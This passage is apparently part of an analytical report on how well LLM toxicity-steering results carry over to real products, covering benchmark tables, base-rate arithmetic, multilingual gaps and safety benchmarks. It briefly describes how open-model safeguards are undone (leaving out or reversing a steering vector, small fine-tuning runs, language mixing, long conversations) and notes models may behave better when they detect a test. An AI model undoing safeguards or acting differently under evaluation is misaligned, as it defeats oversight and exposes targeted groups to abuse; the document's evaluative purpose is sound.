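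| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 to 0.183 (−27%) | 0.299 to 0.214 (−28%) | 0.475 to 0.364 (−23%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.178 to 0.139 (−22%) | 0.228 to 0.155 (−32%) | 0.387 to 0.348 (−10%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 to 0.121 (−24%) | 0.236 to 0.194 (−18%) | 0.310 to 0.248 (−20%) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.256 to 0.152 (−40%) | 0.283 to 0.145 (−49%) | 0.456 to 0.381 (−16%) |

Toxicity fell in every case, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the text, ranging from 16% to 49% for Qwen. On Llama, the vectors also worked well on a dataset they weren't made from. A vector made from ToxiGen pairs lowered the score on Implicit Hate to 0.216, almost the same score as with a vector made from Implicit Hate itself.

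These results are better evidence about toxicity in general than about veiled hate, because Detoxify, like Perspective API, is probably weak at detecting veiled hate. Steering doubled the time per prompt, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds, and lowered Llama's accuracy on school math problems from 51% to 47%.

One of the paper's controls is hard to interpret. A variant of the method makes a new vector for each prompt from the most similar pairs, and lowers Llama's ToxiGen score to 0.173. The researchers then shuffled which polite paraphrase went with which toxic one, and report that the score returned to 0.248. But for k pairs of polite activations nᵢ and toxic activations tᵢ, the paper's formula for this control averages the differences, and

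(1/k) Σᵢ (nᵢ − tᵢ) = n̄ − t̄

whatever the pairing. Shuffling within the retrieved pairs should have left the vector unchanged. The experiment must have differed from its description, so it is weak evidence that the pairing matters. The benefit of ParaTox more likely comes from having the same topics and groups on both sides.

### Other languages

Almost all these tests are in English. Dan and colleagues conclude in their June 2026 survey that methods often work less well in languages with little training data or complex word forms. Training on safe text or on preferences in one language can still reduce toxicity in others, especially when the preference data cover many languages evenly. However, it can also make the model write worse in languages other than English.

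Methods that work while the model generates text can be hard to extend to other languages. DExperts needs a toxic and a non-toxic model for each language, and many languages lack the text to train them. A developer can translate a text into English, detoxify it and translate it back, but this may change its meaning. Early analyses suggest that a steering vector from one language might work in another, but researchers have barely tested this.

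Many people also mix languages in one sentence or write one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Dan and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts that mixed languages drew unsafe responses more often than prompts in one language. An English test of a steering vector is therefore very weak evidence about a product for people who mix Hindi and English, especially if the classifier is also worse at judging their language.

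### Real conversations

People seldom send a chatbot half of a hateful sentence and wait for the rest. When Schneider and colleagues read 500 highly toxic conversations, most of which users had turned toxic, they found the most toxic message in each and sorted the conversations by what had led to it:

- *Demanded*: the user asked for abuse, and any harmless reply would have ignored the request. One user wanted an antisemitic speech in the voice of a dictator.
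- *Provoked*: the user invited abuse, but a harmless reply could still have met the request. One told the model to play a pirate who was allowed to insult people.
- *Hinted*: the context left room for abuse that the user had no reason to expect. Asked for funnier names for a wartime newsreel company, a model suggested a slogan against the Japanese.
- *Emotional reaction*: the user swore at the model after a refusal or a poor answer.
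- *Voluntary*: nothing earlier in the conversation had suggested toxicity. This was usually the user's opening message.

Continuing a hateful half-sentence most resembles the provoked case, since the prompt pushes towards abuse but allows a harmless ending. A method that does well on the test might also help with provoked and hinted abuse. But when a user demands abuse, the model can avoid it only by refusing or by writing something the user didn't ask for.

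The study covers only conversations in which at least one message scored 0.25 or higher on OpenAI's moderation tool, so it probably missed most veiled hate. Schneider and colleagues also disagreed with the tool's classification in 8% of the conversations. For example, the tool had flagged a programming question about removing "children", meaning parts of a web page.

Real conversations can also be long. Dan and colleagues cite research in which models became much easier to push into unsafe responses as a conversation went on. A test with one prompt and one continuation can't detect that.

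### A base-rate example

A reduction in toxicity on hateful input matters more when such input is common. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in their collection and 6.05% in WildChat. Most of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual, and the rest make up about 0.7% of all user messages in WildChat. The tool may miss veiled hate, but 1% seems a reasonable guess for the share of hateful input to a general chatbot.

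Let p be the share of messages that are hateful, a the chance of a toxic reply to a hateful message, and b the chance of a toxic reply to any other message. Then

Overall toxic rate = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose steering lowers the rate of toxic replies from 40% to 10% on hateful prompts and from 2% to 1.5% on other prompts. If 1% of prompts are hateful, the overall rate falls from 2.4% to 1.6%. Toxic replies would fall by a third overall, but by three-quarters in a test that used only hateful prompts.

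| Share of messages that are hateful | Overall rate before | Overall rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 33% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 59% |
| 50% | 21.0% | 5.8% | 73% |

The last row might describe a tool for moderators, for which the test is much more relevant.

In the 1% case, over 60% of the improvement comes from replies to ordinary messages, which a test on hateful prompts doesn't cover. If steering had no effect on those replies, the overall toxic rate would fall by only 13%. If steering raised their toxic rate from 2% to above 2.3%, the product would become more toxic overall despite its excellent test result.

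The rates a and b also depend on the product. Role-play made some models much more toxic in the experiment by Nudo and colleagues, so a company that offers role-play would need to measure both rates in that setting.

### From toxic text to harm

Even an accurate count of toxic replies measures harm imperfectly, because it gives an insult requested for a comic sketch the same weight as one sent to a teenager who asked for help with homework. Detoxification studies generally evaluate only the text and don't track how it affects the people who read it.

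Some evidence suggests that readers care about abuse from a machine. In the ToxiGen study by Hartvigsen and colleagues, raters judged statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a person or an AI system as the writer. The paper also cites psychological research that links veiled hate to distress among its targets and to stronger stereotypes among others. Steering that turns crude hate into polite hate may therefore prevent less harm than the score suggests. The polite version could even spread more easily if someone posts it on a platform whose filters mainly detect crude words.

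### Who can switch it off?

All of this assumes that whoever runs the model wants it to produce less toxic text. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the steering out, or add the toxicity vector instead of subtracting it.

Retraining and weight edits are harder to leave out because they change the downloaded file, but further training can undo them. Lee and colleagues found that preference training bypasses toxic vectors without removing them, which suggests that a little further training may be enough to undo it. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a small toxic dataset in one language made a model unsafe in other languages too.

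A low score therefore helps mainly in judging the risk of accidental abuse in a cooperating company's product, and hardly at all in judging the risk from a propagandist who runs the model at home.

Cooperating companies can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. Dan and colleagues cite another experiment in which models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after being trained on a new language with no harmful data. A company that customises an open model should repeat the toxicity test afterwards, even if its training data are harmless.

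### Small test models and current products

Most toxicity steering experiments use models with 117 million to 14 billion parameters. Leading open models are far larger. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, already had 671 billion.

A method that works on a small model may not work on a larger one. *CausalDetox* presents a check on Vicuna 13B as confirmation that its method generalises, but the best of four settings lowered the score on that model from 0.213 to 0.204, a 4% reduction, compared with 22% on Vicuna 7B. The table also labels the intervention with the name of the older method that *CausalDetox* builds on, so it is unclear which of the two the researchers tested.

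Current chat models also have less toxicity to remove. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used prompts designed to get past safeguards and scored the responses with Perspective API. Most models had low average toxicity, with a few extreme responses. For such models, a company would learn more from measuring how often extreme responses occur than from seeing the average fall further.

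Developers' own safety reports have been hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that each developer tended to report its own narrow selection of benchmarks. It also cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant to standardise such tests. It sends over 24,000 prompts per language to a chat model, half of them kept private, and a group of evaluator models judges the responses. The paper that introduced it, *AILuminate*, lists hate among the 12 hazards covered. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, so a company worried about hate can check the hate grade instead of the overall one.

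The grades are coarse. A model graded "Good" produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as a reference system, so one "Good" model can produce three times as many as another. Only "Excellent" has a stated absolute standard, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses. In the French results, MLCommons gave an overall grade of "Good" to Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, two open models from 2024 that were tested without external filters. Models from some providers, including xAI and Tencent, were left out.

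Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use. When testers tried to get past the safeguards, every model did worse.

The newest comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), introduces a safety index for 56 models but provides little information about hate. It runs open models locally without separate safety classifiers, which is the right way to judge how the weights behave on their own. But the index by design excludes bias and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, and hate speech isn't among the risks given as examples. A model could therefore rank high and still write contemptuous text about minorities.

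### Why developers use the test anyway

Developers have good reasons to test on hateful prompts, mainly that they need far fewer replies to detect a change. In the base-rate example, toxic replies to hateful messages fell from 40% to 10%. A developer needs only about 30 replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large. To have the same chance of detecting the overall fall from 2.4% to 1.6% in ordinary traffic, they need about 4,800 replies from each version. Testing twenty steering strengths would therefore take about 600 replies to hateful prompts, or 96,000 replies in ordinary traffic.

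The test is also good at catching regressions, which are updates that accidentally make a model worse. A developer can rerun the same 1,000 prompts after every update, with the same settings and the same version of the classifier. A rise in the toxic fraction from 2% to 4% would then probably not be due to chance. The developer can see that something has changed and look at the outputs, even without knowing what the score means for real users.

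Good safety tests can be even smaller. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. The same approach could detect when a provider had changed the model behind an online service. They didn't study continuations of hateful text, and they warn that overall benchmark scores are hard to trust, partly because models may behave better when they detect a test.

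Rankings of methods may also carry over to new text better than percentage reductions do. *CausalDetox* had lower average toxicity than the older method it builds on for all four models in the table above on all three datasets, even though the size of the reductions varied widely. But all those comparisons used the same classifier, and a method that had learned to produce toxic text the classifier misses could get the lower score in every comparison.

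### What to ask about a reported reduction

A company considering such a method needs results for the exact model, format and instructions it will use, with and without steering. If its product uses a chat template and a system prompt that forbids abuse, the paper's unsteered base model is the wrong baseline.

It should then ask for the continuations themselves, since a few dozen will often show whether the method made the text civil or just removed the swearing. It should also ask for results broken down by language and by targeted group. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication ran seven moderation systems, including Perspective API, on 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups. The systems were inconsistent, more so for some groups than others. An average from one classifier could therefore hide a failure to protect one group.

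If nobody has tested the method on ordinary messages, the company can test it on a sample of its own traffic. For each version of the model, it could have people label 200 replies to hateful messages and 2,000 replies to ordinary ones, then weight the two toxicity rates by each kind of message's share of traffic. That sample is too small to confirm a fall from 2% to 1.5% on ordinary messages, but it would probably reveal a rise to 4%. The same people could mark replies that steering had made useless.
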